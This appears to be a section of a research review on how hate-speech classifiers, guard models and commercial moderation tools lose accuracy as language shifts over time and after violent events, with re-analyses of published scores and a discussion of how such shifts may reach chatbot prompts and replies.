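| Spanish, several kinds of hate | 10 months | 55% | 42% | 10% | 3% |
| English, abuse and hate | 10 days | 84% | 77% | 2% | 2% |
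| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 64% | 75% | 11% | 19% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that classifiers' performance drops more over longer periods. The loss in F1 score was large for the first two collections and less than one point for the other three. The Chinese collection is an exception because it covers the longest period but shows almost no loss. For the Spanish collection, the F1 score hardly changed, but the classifier missed more of the later hate speech and raised fewer false alarms.

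The largest drop comes mostly from posts about one television programme. Many of the later abusive posts in the first English collection are about *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking competition whose 2015 season had two unpopular contestants called Kat and Andre. The collection includes posts found by searching for the show's name. The training posts hardly mentioned the show, which gave the classifier no basis for associating "Kat" with women or abuse. It passed a post calling her a horrible person, which annotators who knew the show had labelled as sexist. The classifier was more likely to label a post correctly when it also contained a word such as "girls".

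This decline is tied to a nonviolent event, but a suspect's name could cause the same kind of error after an attack. The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary traffic, because the researchers' search terms collected so many posts about the show. Some of the labels are also debatable, since disliking a contestant is not obviously sexist.

Jin and colleagues tested this explanation by removing words linked to particular topics, including the contestants' names, from the data. The gap in F1 score between tests on posts from mixed dates and tests on the latest posts shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7. About three quarters of the gap remained, so either the removal missed some clues or the later posts differed in other ways too. Jin and colleagues suggest that scores on the Chinese dataset held up because its builders had searched for general terms such as "feminism" instead of current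 events.

They did not trace the Italian decline to any event. The collection covers more than two years, so testing only on the last posts cannot show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

The ten-day collection, from March 30 to April 8, 2017, happens to include the start of a military crisis. The test posts begin on April 7, the day American missiles struck a Syrian air base after a chemical attack, and Jin and colleagues found that Syria was one of the main topics in the posts. Recall fell modestly within days, from 84% to 77%, and the false positive rate barely changed. However, the posts cover every kind of abuse, and much of it probably had nothing to do with Syria.

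The later study by Ushio and Camacho-Collados used the same English collection and had the same problem with the cooking show, so it does not independently confirm these results. Of the five tasks they compared, hate-speech detection suffered most from outdated training data.

| Task | Average loss without training posts from the test period, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hate-speech detection | 4.5 |
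| Recognising names of people, places and other things | 2.4 |
| Deciding which person or thing a name refers to | 1.7 |
| Sorting posts by topic | 0.8 |
| Judging whether a post is positive or negative | −0.1 |

They suggest that the first three tasks depend more on names and events, whereas a reader can usually judge a post's mood without knowing whom it is about. For hate speech, when both training sets had the same share of hateful posts, the average relative gain from using newer posts fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and newer posts made results slightly worse for two of the ten models. The remaining decline is at least partly tied to the show. Both examples of hate that they print attack Kat, and every model classified them correctly only when its training data included posts from the test period.

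### When a model has read about the event

A developer could try to prepare a classifier for an event by training its underlying language model on recent unlabelled text, which is faster than collecting labels. All ten models in Ushio and Camacho-Collados's hate-speech test had been trained on text that ran to at least 2019, four years after the test posts. They still did worse without labelled posts from the test period. In tasks where only some models had been trained on text from the test period, those models had no clear advantage.

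Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, offers a possible explanation. He first tried to test hate detection month by month on posts from Gab, a network popular with the far right. The test failed because each monthly test set contained only about 33 hateful posts, so a single post changed recall by three percentage points and the results varied randomly. This shows that even a monthly test needs a lot of labelled data, but it doesn't show whether detection declined.

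He therefore switched to 36 months of Reddit comments, where labels were plentiful, and had BERT guess which of five political forums each comment came from. Training BERT on a million unlabelled news comments from a given month made it slightly better at predicting missing words in political comments from that month. The improvement was greatest for names in the news, such as Brett Kavanaugh, whom the US Senate confirmed as a Supreme Court justice in October 2018. But this training did not clearly help BERT tell the forums apart. Users of every forum were writing about Kavanaugh, so recognizing his name did not reveal where a comment had been posted. Training on labelled comments from the right month did improve BERT's guesses.

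After an attack, a model that has learned the name of the town probably still has to learn which messages containing it are hateful. This knowledge can also go out of date quickly as the news changes. For example, a fragment of Kavanaugh's name appeared in 107 of 5,000 comments in September 2018 and in no more than nine in any month after December.

### Gradual and sudden decline

Researchers who study changing data distinguish gradual drift, which adds up over months or years, from abrupt drift, which follows a sudden change such as a pandemic. The newspaper comments show signs of both. In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the 20 months into five blocks of four months, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. F1 scores generally fell as the gap between training and testing grew, by up to 0.31. They were lowest for the block from March to June 2020, when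 the vocabulary had also changed most.

The losses were much larger when a classifier judged later comments than when it judged earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest that this is because readers keep referring to old stories, so newer comments contain much of the old vocabulary as well as the new. Röttger found the same asymmetry on Reddit, but it may not hold over longer periods. *ParsHate* (2026), which covers Persian posts from 2013 to 2022, reports losses on the early years that shrank when classifiers were trained on posts from all years. Its classifiers were based on Llama 3 and Gemma 3, so models much newer than BERT can also depend on the dates of their training data.

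Research on other tasks supports the idea of a sudden drop in performance. In *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, Müller and Salathé (2020) tracked classifiers that judged attitudes to vaccines. Performance fell by more than 20% over three years, with most of the drop in a ten-month period, which they link to the pandemic. BERT scored higher than a simpler model but also declined. Performance fell most on negative attitudes, the least common in their data. Hate speech is also rare, so its detection may be similarly vulnerable.

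A classifier can also become outdated within a single crisis. *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (2021) trained BERT to classify posts from disasters such as Hurricane Sandy. Training only on earlier posts lowered the F1 score by 4.1 to 6.5 points compared with training on posts from a mix of dates. This suggests that labels from the first days of a crisis may be less useful for classifying later posts, although the task was not hate detection.

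Whether a decline looks sudden also depends on how often researchers measure it. Justen and colleagues describe the vaccine result as a sudden drop in early 2020, whereas Müller and Salathé report that most of it happened over ten months. The jump that Justen and colleagues found in their own data in March could have happened in one week or built up over four. None of these studies has daily scores, though the onset of a crisis may last only days. An operator can keep up with a gradual decline by retraining regularly, but a sudden one may be over before the next scheduled update.

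### A general model on the same posts

Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a 30-billion-parameter chatbot based on Meta's first LLaMA model, on the two English collections. It resembles today's systems more closely than the others in these studies do. They gave it a one-line instruction to say whether a text was abusive, without any labelled examples. In the ten-day collection, its F1 score was 70.5 on mixed dates and 70.8 on the latest posts. In the collection with the cooking show, it was 64.3 on mixed dates and 71.5 on the latest posts.

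The model used no labelled posts that could become outdated, so its improved performance suggests that the latest posts were easier to judge. Those posts contained more swearing, which Jin and colleagues think made them easier. If they were also easier for the trained classifiers, outdated training data hurt those classifiers' performance even more than their scores indicate.

A classifier with stable scores does not always outperform one whose scores fall. On the latest posts about the cooking show, OpenAssistant beat ordinary RoBERTa, which had fallen from 83.3 to 66.3. But a version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 other hate-speech collections still scored 74.7 after its own decline. In the ten-day collection, both versions of RoBERTa scored at least 17 points higher than OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant's developers also trained it years after the posts appeared, so its training data may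 have included information about the events behind them, which no filter has at the onset of a crisis.

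## Language models and commercial moderation tools tested on changing hate speech

*Hatevolution*, by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, is the broadest test so far of how newer language models cope with changing hate speech. Most of the decline in the published scores comes from a falling share of hateful comments in the test data. The scores therefore support a milder conclusion than the one often drawn from the study, which is that these models age badly too.

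### Twenty models on Reddit comments

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit comments and scored them separately for each year from 2017 to 2022. The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, several sizes of the open models FLAN-T5 and mT0, and two commercial moderation tools, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. They ran the Moderation API with "text-moderation-latest", not the newer Omni-moderation model. They asked each chat-style model to classify comments as "respectful" or "toxic" without giving it labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores for comments labelled hateful.

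| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Moderation API | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

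Most models' scores on hateful comments fell over the six years, while their scores on harmless comments rose. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that the models fail to keep up with changes in meaning, topic and tone. But a falling share of hateful comments would produce the same pattern, as it did in the Italian study of AlBERTo.

### How much of the decline comes from prevalence

Results from FLAN-T5-small, one of the weakest models, show that the prevalence of hateful comments did fall. The model scored zero on hateful comments every year, apparently because it labeled every comment respectful. Yet its F1 score on harmless comments rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022. If the model always gave the same label, the score must have risen because a larger share of the comments were harmless.

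Its scores also reveal by how much. If a model calls everything harmless, its recall for harmless comments is 1 and its precision equals their share of the sample, q. The F1 score is then 2q ÷ (1 + q), which rearranges to

q = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

For 2017, this gives 0.6708 ÷ 1.3292, or 50.5% harmless and 49.5% hateful. For 2022, the hateful share is 29.4%.

With the prevalence known, GPT-4o's two F1 scores are enough to recover its recall and false positive rate. Let e be the share of comments it judged wrongly, h its F1 score on hateful comments and n its F1 score on harmless ones. Misses and false alarms count as errors for both labels, so

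share correctly flagged = e × h ÷ (2 × (1 − h))

share correctly passed = e × n ÷ (2 × (1 − n))

These two shares and e add up to 1. In 2017, h was 0.7619 and n was 0.7368, so GPT-4o correctly flagged 1.6e and correctly passed 1.4e. The total is 4e, so e is 25%, the share correctly flagged is 40% and the share correctly passed is 35%. Recall was therefore 40 ÷ 49.5, or 81%, and the false positive rate was 1 − 35 ÷ 50.5, or 31%. The same steps give the other years. These figures are calculated from the published table, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not report them.

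| GPT-4o | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 49% | 38% | 33% | 32% | 30% | 29% |
| F1 score, hateful | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 81% | 88% | 87% | 81% | 85% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 36% | 36% | 34% | 37% | 36% |

GPT-4o caught the same share of hateful comments in 2022 as in 2017, but its F1 score fell, mostly because hateful comments were less common in 2022. With its 2017 detection and false positive rates, the lower prevalence alone would have cut the score from 0.76 to about 0.63, roughly four fifths of the actual fall. The rest comes from a higher false positive rate.

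The calculation assumes that FLAN-T5-small gave the same answer for every comment and that all models judged the same comments. The second assumption is not quite true, because Di Bonaventura and colleagues dropped any answer that was neither "respectful" nor "toxic". The Moderation API always returns a usable score, so its results can be used to check the calculation. Its 2017 results match a sample of 120 comments, 60 of them hateful, with two of the hateful comments caught. GPT-4o's results fit the same sample exactly, with 48 hateful comments caught and 18 false alarms. For 2022, the scores fit 719 comments, about 215 of them hateful. On these counts, GPT-4o's recall was 80% in both years and its false positive rate rose from 30% to 36%.

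With only 60 harmless comments from 2017, that rise could easily be due to chance. The sample is also too small to rule out a real fall in recall of up to about 12 percentage points.

Applying the same method to other models gives a similar picture.

| | F1 score, 2017 and 2022 | Recall, 2017 and 2022 | False positive rate, 2017 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68, 0.53 | 87%, 93% | 66%, 67% |
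| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75, 0.56 | 74%, 66% | 23%, 30% |
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 49%, 49% | 44%, 44% |
| Perspective | 0.49, 0.44 | 35%, 34% | 8%, 8% |
| Moderation API | 0.06, 0.06 | 3%, 3% | under 1%, under 1% |

Neither of mT0-large's error rates changed, although Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite it as their example of a model that got worse on hateful comments and better on harmless ones. FLAN-T5-xl does seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, and some related models changed in the same direction. These models all classified the same 120 comments from 2017, so their similar results add little evidence.

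### What the comments were

The Reddit comments are a poor sample of English hate speech. They come from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues built from forums popular in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia (*Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*, 2023). About 81% of the comments are in Indonesian and 11% in Malay, because the researchers chose comments that a language detector classified as one of those two languages. They then translated the data with Google Translate to test an English classifier. The "English version" that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used is almost certainly this translation.

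Machine translation can replace a new slang word with a standard one or leave it unchanged, and either would spoil a test of how models handle new meanings. Comments translated from Indonesian also cannot be used to test whether a model recognises "gammon" as an insult. In Haber and colleagues' own tests, a classifier trained on the translations caught 50% of the attacks, compared with 68% for one trained on Indonesian tweets and given the original text.

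The labels also cover more than hate speech. Annotators marked "online attacks", meaning anger or malice directed at an identifiable target. Of these attacks, 71% were on individuals and only 9% were on groups defined by characteristics such as race or religion, so the Moderation API's recall of 3% is weak evidence about how well it detects hate speech. All three annotators agreed on only 49% of comments.

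Prevalence did fall in Haber and colleagues' data. In their full set of 15,000 comments, attacks made up 51.9% of comments from 2017 and 38.7% of comments from 2022. The levels in the 3,000-comment test set are lower because it contains all 1,000 comments that the team drew at random. The team found many of the other comments by searching for abusive words or using a classifier to find likely attacks, so the decline may not reflect any change on Reddit.

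### New words in the same sentence

For a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of sentences from NeoBench, a collection for testing models on new words. The sentences in each pair are identical except that the second replaces one word with a new word or phrase that has the same meaning. The new words date from 2020 to 2023 and include "long covid", "doomscrolling" and "ice" for petrol and diesel cars. A good filter should therefore classify both sentences the same way.

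Six of the 20 models changed their verdict for more than 10% of the pairs. FLAN-T5-large had the highest rate, at 16.0%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 14.9%. GPT-4o changed its verdict for 9.4% of pairs and Perspective for 2.9%. A low rate is not necessarily a good sign. The Moderation API never changed its verdict, apparently because it classified every sentence as harmless.

The experiment hardly tests recall, because few of the sentences are hateful. If the Moderation API flagged none of the sentences, its average F1 score of 0.484 implies that about 6% of them, or roughly 21 of the 341, were hateful. GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in about 32 pairs, so at least a third of those pairs must be harmless. Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not report whether a new word made models more or less likely to flag a sentence.

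The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary synonyms. Pinneri and Louizos found that guard models can change their verdict when someone merely rephrases a reply, so some of these changes may not be due to the words being new. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results also suggest this. Its training data ended in September 2021, yet it changed its verdict for 12.4% of pairs with words from 2020 and the same share of pairs with words from 2022, which it had probably never seen.

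### Whether standard benchmarks predict these results

Di Bonaventura and colleagues claim that models with high scores on standard hate-speech benchmarks do no better on changing language than models with low scores, or even do worse. They ranked the 20 models on four benchmarks and on their own two tests, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Seven of the eight correlations they report are negative.

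All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, and they are wide because there are only 20 models. So even as published, the results do not show that models with good benchmark scores tend to perform poorly on changing language.

The published correlations also differ from those recalculated from the F1 scores that Di Bonaventura and colleagues list for each model. The table compares the two sets.

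| Benchmark | Reddit comments, published | Reddit comments, recalculated | New words, published | New words, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | 0.70 | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | 0.70 | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | 0.75 | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.66 | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) | 0.57 |

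The eight models with the lowest average scores on the Reddit comments are all among the nine lowest on HateCheck, which would be very unlikely if the correlation were negative. Using the same method as Di Bonaventura and colleagues, the 90% interval around the correlation of 0.70 is about 0.44 to 0.85. The result for the new-word test depends on how success is measured. The recalculation uses F1 scores, whereas a ranking by changed verdicts would favour models that give every sentence the same answer.

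Benchmarks are still a rough guide for choosing among good models. A version of RoBERTa trained on sentences that people had written to fool earlier versions came first on HateCheck, with a score of 0.95, but only ninth on the Reddit comments. GPT-4o came fifth on HateCheck and first on the comments.

### Posts from around October 7

Wiedemann and Wehrend's German study is closer to a crisis. Before choosing a model to label all their posts, they tested 15 open-weight models on the 803 posts that an expert had labelled. These results show how well six of the models classified posts as antisemitic at all or not, without information about who wrote them.

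| | Released | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31b | 2026 | 87% | 78% | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.6 27b | 2026 | 86% | 77% | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 2025 | 74% | 83% | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3 32b | 2025 | 76% | 78% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70b | 2024 | 68% | 86% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 2024 | 49% | 66% | 0.56 |

Adding the author or channel name raised the best score, Gemma 4 31b's, to 0.83. Newer models were not always better, as Gemma 4 26b, also from 2026, caught only 48% of the antisemitic posts. Wiedemann and Wehrend chose gpt-oss 120b for the main study because it was about five times faster than the top models. Companies running a live filter face the same trade-off between speed and detection quality.

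These are good results for a hard task, but they do not directly predict performance on live traffic. Judging by the scores, about 36% of the labelled posts were antisemitic, far more than on German Facebook, and gpt-oss 120b flagged roughly 17% of the harmless ones. It flagged 1.8% of all Facebook posts, so its false positive rate there cannot have been much above 1.8%. The labelled harmless posts were unusually hard to classify, since the researchers had picked many of the 803 posts because a model had marked them as possibly antisemitic. The researchers also put examples from the labelled posts into the models' instructions, which may have raised the scores.

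gpt-oss 120b's results varied greatly by theme. Its F1 score was 0.81 for calls to boycott Israel, 0.79 for describing Israel as a colonial project, 0.74 for claims of Jewish power and conspiracy, and 0.72 for accusations of genocide. It was 0.37 for portraying Jews or Israelis as evil, 0.27 for insults and 0.07 for blaming Israel alone for the conflict. When the model labelled a post as an insult, it was right only 18% of the time. Many of these figures rest on few examples, such as 17 posts that blamed Israel alone, of which the model found one.

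Some of the unevenness probably comes from the labels. The two human coders also often disagreed about which posts portrayed Jews as evil or blamed Israel alone, while they mostly agreed about genocide accusations and comparisons with apartheid. But they agreed almost perfectly on which posts called Israel a terrorist state, and the model still missed 58% of those. A filter can block a post without naming the right theme, so confusing one theme with another matters less for filtering than for these scores. But a post that fits only a theme the model handles badly is more likely to get through.

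The attack changed the balance of these themes, which could change a filter's overall recall, but Wiedemann and Wehrend do not report separate scores for posts from before and after it.

### Why these tests do not show what happens at onset

Every model in the German study was released after the October 7 attack, the oldest in 2024. Their training data may have included months of news reports, arguments and research about the attack and the war in Gaza. No filter in use when the crisis began had this data or the hindsight that went into the codebook. The scores therefore show how well models can sort crisis posts when their training data could include material about the crisis.

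Researchers call this kind of overlap "contamination". A model's training data may include reports that identify a suspect or explain a new phrase. It may also include the test posts with their correct labels, in which case a high score could partly reflect memorization. Both can make a filter look better than it was at onset, and both are hard to rule out because few developers publish their training data.

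The Reddit test may also be contaminated, because GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, a year after the last comment and three months after Haber and colleagues presented their labelled dataset at a conference. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found no sign of contamination in the new-word test when they compared words from different years. But the rates they list for 2023 suggest that only about eight pairs came from that year, too few for the comparison to show much.

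GPT-3.5 Turbo is a partial exception, since its training data ended before the 2022 comments were written. It did about as well on those comments as on older ones. By the calculation above, its recall was 93% in 2022, compared with 87% to 94% from 2017 to 2021, and its false positive rate was 67%, compared with 62% to 68%. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that flags two thirds of harmless comments is likely to catch most hateful ones too, and yearly figures could hide a drop in performance that lasted only two weeks.

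Training a model on unlabelled text from a period may also not be enough for it to classify posts from that period well. The Llama 3 classifier in *ParsHate* was trained on labelled posts only from 2020 to early 2023, and it did worse on the earliest posts even though Llama 3's original training data probably included plenty of text from those years. Similarly, Ushio and Camacho-Collados found that recent text helped their models little without recent labels.

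### Tests from 2026

No published study appears to have tested a current guard model on labelled hate speech about an event later than its training data. The closest test is in *PersonaHate*, where Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) evaluated models and moderation tools on New-Wave Hate, a benchmark of six topics they call emerging. The table gives F1 scores for five of these systems.

| | Anti-Asian hate | Russia–Ukraine war | Older or younger people | Vaccines | Capitol riot | Masks |
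|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Zhang and colleagues present the low scores as a failure to adapt to new topics. Yet the pandemic, the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had been in the news for years by the time of the test. The scores also do not depend simply on how recent the topics are, since most of the systems scored far better on the war in Ukraine, the most recent event, than on masks or the Capitol riot.

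Whether the abuse targets a protected characteristic explains the scores better. Anti-Asian abuse and abuse of Russians or Ukrainians attack people for their ethnicity or nationality, which every major definition of hate speech covers. Wearing a mask, refusing a vaccine or supporting a riot is not a protected characteristic, so a system that allows abuse of anti-vaccine campaigners may be following its own policy. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and weaker model than Claude Opus 4.6, scored almost twice as high on masks, more likely because it uses a broader definition of hate than because it knows more about the pandemic.

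Zhang and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 1% of the hateful posts about the Capitol riot. Its F1 score for those posts could then be no higher than 0.02, but their table gives 0.41, so the scores may have another problem. Differences in how common hate speech is in each topic could also account for part of the spread in scores.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on 7,838 texts that language models had written about various groups. It caught 85% of the hate based on religion, 80% based on race, 77% based on gender and 73% based on sexuality. If an event moved hate from religion towards sexuality, this filter would miss more of it, even if every insult was years old. The Orlando nightclub shooting, after which hostile terms for both Muslims and gay people became more common, could have had this effect.

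### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective, one of the tools researchers have most often used for such comparisons, at the end of 2026 and will not offer direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they found 241 papers that used or studied it.

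Perspective is a poor measure of hate because it scores toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Decoding Antisemitism's *Decoding Hate* cites studies in which about three quarters of antisemitic comments scored below the toxicity thresholds. Perspective's recall on the Reddit comments was about a third.

Perspective was also unsuitable for measuring change over time, because Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. The classification changed from toxic to non-toxic for about 10,000 texts and the other way for 232, although the texts were the same. Someone who scored posts before an attack and again a month later could have mistaken the effect of such an update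 for a change in what people were writing.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study them, but nobody will be able to run Perspective on posts about an attack in 2027.

Open-weight guard models avoid both problems because anyone can keep an unchanged copy. A researcher could already run Llama Guard 4, whose training data ends in August 2024, on the posts that CyberWell and the Online Hate Prevention Institute collected after the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025. That would give a first estimate of the model's recall on hate speech too recent to be in its training data. The researcher would also need similar posts from before the attack to tell whether recall had fallen.

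## Whether what people ask chatbots shifts as social media posts do

New hate speech on social media affects a chatbot's filter only if similar language also appears in users' requests or the model's replies. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but no published study of chat logs appears to have tracked hateful requests during a violent event.

### How an event reaches a chatbot

| What the user does | Example after an attack | What the filter has to judge |
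|---|---|---|
| Asks about the news | Was the gunman a migrant? | A short question, usually in ordinary words |
| Asks for a text | A post demanding that a religious group leave the country | The instruction, then the model's draft |
| Pastes in a text to translate, summarise or explain | A post containing a new code word | Someone else's words, then the model's version of them |
| Sets up a role-play | The chatbot plays an admirer of the gunman | A fictional frame, then hostile lines in character |
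| Asks a chatbot that searches the web | What are people saying about the attack? | The question, then a reply based on pages from that day |

Most political requests to chatbots are for information or an explanation. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to label users' messages in 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. Political content, which includes war and immigration, appeared in 3.9% of conversations. Users asked for information or an explanation in 64.7% of the political messages, asked for writing or editing in 13.0%, asked the model to process a document in 11.8%, and expressed an opinion or argued in 9.4%.

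Zu did not count fictional politics, so these figures leave out most role-play. Role-play is common in WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of a free ChatGPT service agreed to share. The Washington Post sorted 458 WildChat queries by hand and classed 21% as creative writing or role-play, according to Willison (2024).

Grok, the chatbot built into X, receives social media language most directly, because users can tag it under any post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 prompts from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% were replies in existing threads. About 18% asked Grok to verify something, and 4% asked it to explain, summarise or translate specific content. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and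 September 2025.

A typical request about a social media post is "is this true?", which contains nothing hateful, but the model has to read the post to answer it. To detect any hate speech in the post, a filter has to check it as well as the user's words, and so has to handle the same new slurs, names and rumours as a social media filter.

### Why the effect could be as large, or much smaller

The argument for a large effect is that people paste posts into chatbots, ask for more in the same style and repeat rumours in their questions. A filter that misses a new code word on X will also miss it in a prompt. Prompts can also be harder to judge than posts, since the meaning of a request to "make this funnier" depends entirely on the pasted text.

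Chatbot prompts may shift less than social media posts because people want different things from a chatbot. Someone who wants to understand an attack has little reason to use a code word, and a private chat has no audience to impress. Only 0.4% of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample were harassment, even though Grok's replies are public. The first wave of interest may also be fairly mild. *Grounding Toxicity in Real-World Events across Languages* (2024) reports that the number of online comments about major events peaked when the event broke out, while the toxic share tended to peak later.

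A model without web search can't use a nickname coined after its training unless the user supplies it, so its replies should change less than the prompts do. The model may also refuse a hateful request that the prompt filter missed.

However, a low average rate of hateful requests is weak evidence against a large effect. Hate is rare on social media too, and a small number of hateful requests could change completely in the week after an attack. The size of the effect depends on how many of those requests contain new language and on whether the model and its filters fail on the same ones.

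### Chat logs around an election

The closest thing to a before-and-after study of chat logs is Zu's comparison of WildChat conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump on November 6. Zu fitted a trend on each side of the call and measured the jump between them.

| Change at the call, in percentage points | US users | Users elsewhere |
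|---|---|---|
| Conversations with political content | +3.9 | +1.0 |
| Political conversations in which the user took a position | +8.5 | No clear change |
| Political conversations with emotionally charged language | +6.4 | No clear change |

When US users took a position, their language also became more hostile, by 0.55 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Position-taking rose just as much in political conversations about other subjects, so the rise did not come simply from more people discussing the election.

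Conversations in which users take a political position remain a small share of the total. Across WildChat, 2.3% of North American conversations were political, and users took a position in 8.2% of political conversations worldwide. If those averages had held among US users just before the call, the share of conversations in which users took a political position would have risen from about 0.2% to about 1%. The real increase was probably less than fivefold, because people were already talking about the election.

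These results are good evidence that a public event can change how people write to chatbots within days. They are weaker evidence about hate speech after an attack, because Zu did not measure hate speech, and an election, unlike an attack, has a date known in advance and no victims. The logs also have two problems that bear on this question.

The public WildChat release contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes. The most hostile messages after the election are therefore probably missing, and the true rise in hostility may have been larger. WildChat users are also unusual. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found far more heavy users among them than among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They also found that many later conversations were automated prompts built from templates, so they excluded data from September 2024 onwards,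 including the election period, from their main analysis. Zu found no jump in total traffic, conversation length, language or the mix of models when the election was called, which makes it less likely that automated prompts caused the result.

WildChat's logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, so they also cover the October 7 attack. The original paper, *WildChat* (2024), charts the toxicity of messages by month, but OpenAI's moderation tool classed 88.51% of the toxic user messages as sexual. Even if all the rest had been hateful, twice as many hateful messages would have raised the number of toxic messages by only about 11%.

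A researcher could use the public logs to count the hateful messages that the classifiers missed before and after October 7. A rise would show that more hate got through, but not whether recall had fallen. Calculating recall also requires the hateful messages that the classifiers caught, and the conversations containing those were left out of the public release.

### Social media classifiers on real prompts

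Moving a classifier from social media to a chatbot can cause errors even without an offline crisis. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *ToxicChat*, using 10,166 prompts that users sent to Vicuna, an early open chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. About 7% were toxic. The researchers tested existing tools on half of the prompts and trained their own RoBERTa-based classifier on the other half.

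| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84% | 12% | 0.21 |
| Perspective | 91% | 3% | 0.05 |
| HateBERT | 6% | 77% | 0.12 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 76% | 22% | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa trained on six earlier toxicity datasets | 50% | 37% | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa trained on *ToxicChat* prompts | 76% | 69% | 0.72 |

The last two classifiers have the same design, so the gap between them comes from their training data. Training on about 5,000 real prompts worked better than training on a mixture of film reviews, online comments and other material. Lin and colleagues explain that people on social media state their views directly, while toxic prompts often look like friendly questions or instructions.

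These scores are out of date, because developers now train filters on prompts and OpenAI has replaced the tool in the table. The study also covers all kinds of toxicity, including sexual content, and its prompts come from two ordinary weeks. But it shows that an error rate measured on posts can't simply be applied to prompts. If a classifier's recall fell by ten points on posts about an attack, its recall on prompts might start at a different level and fall by more or less than ten points.

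Adding the chatbot's reply to the prompt raised the classifier's F1 score only from 0.721 to 0.726, and a classifier given only the reply scored 0.633. This slightly weakens the case for relying on plainly worded replies to reveal hateful requests that the filter fails to recognize, although Vicuna's replies in 2023 are a poor guide to those of current models.

### What the model writes back

Filters also check models' replies, and hate written by a model seems easier to detect than hate written by people. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 groups and labelled the results by hand. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts, evidently the same ones Zhang and colleagues later used to test Llama Guard 3. OpenAI's moderation tool had an F1 score of 0.85 on these texts and 0.63 on human-written posts, while Perspective scored 0.82 and 0.68.

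When Shen and colleagues mapped texts by similarity, the human-written texts were more scattered than the model-written ones. This fits the idea that models use more standard wording, which should protect the output filter from some of the changes that follow an attack.

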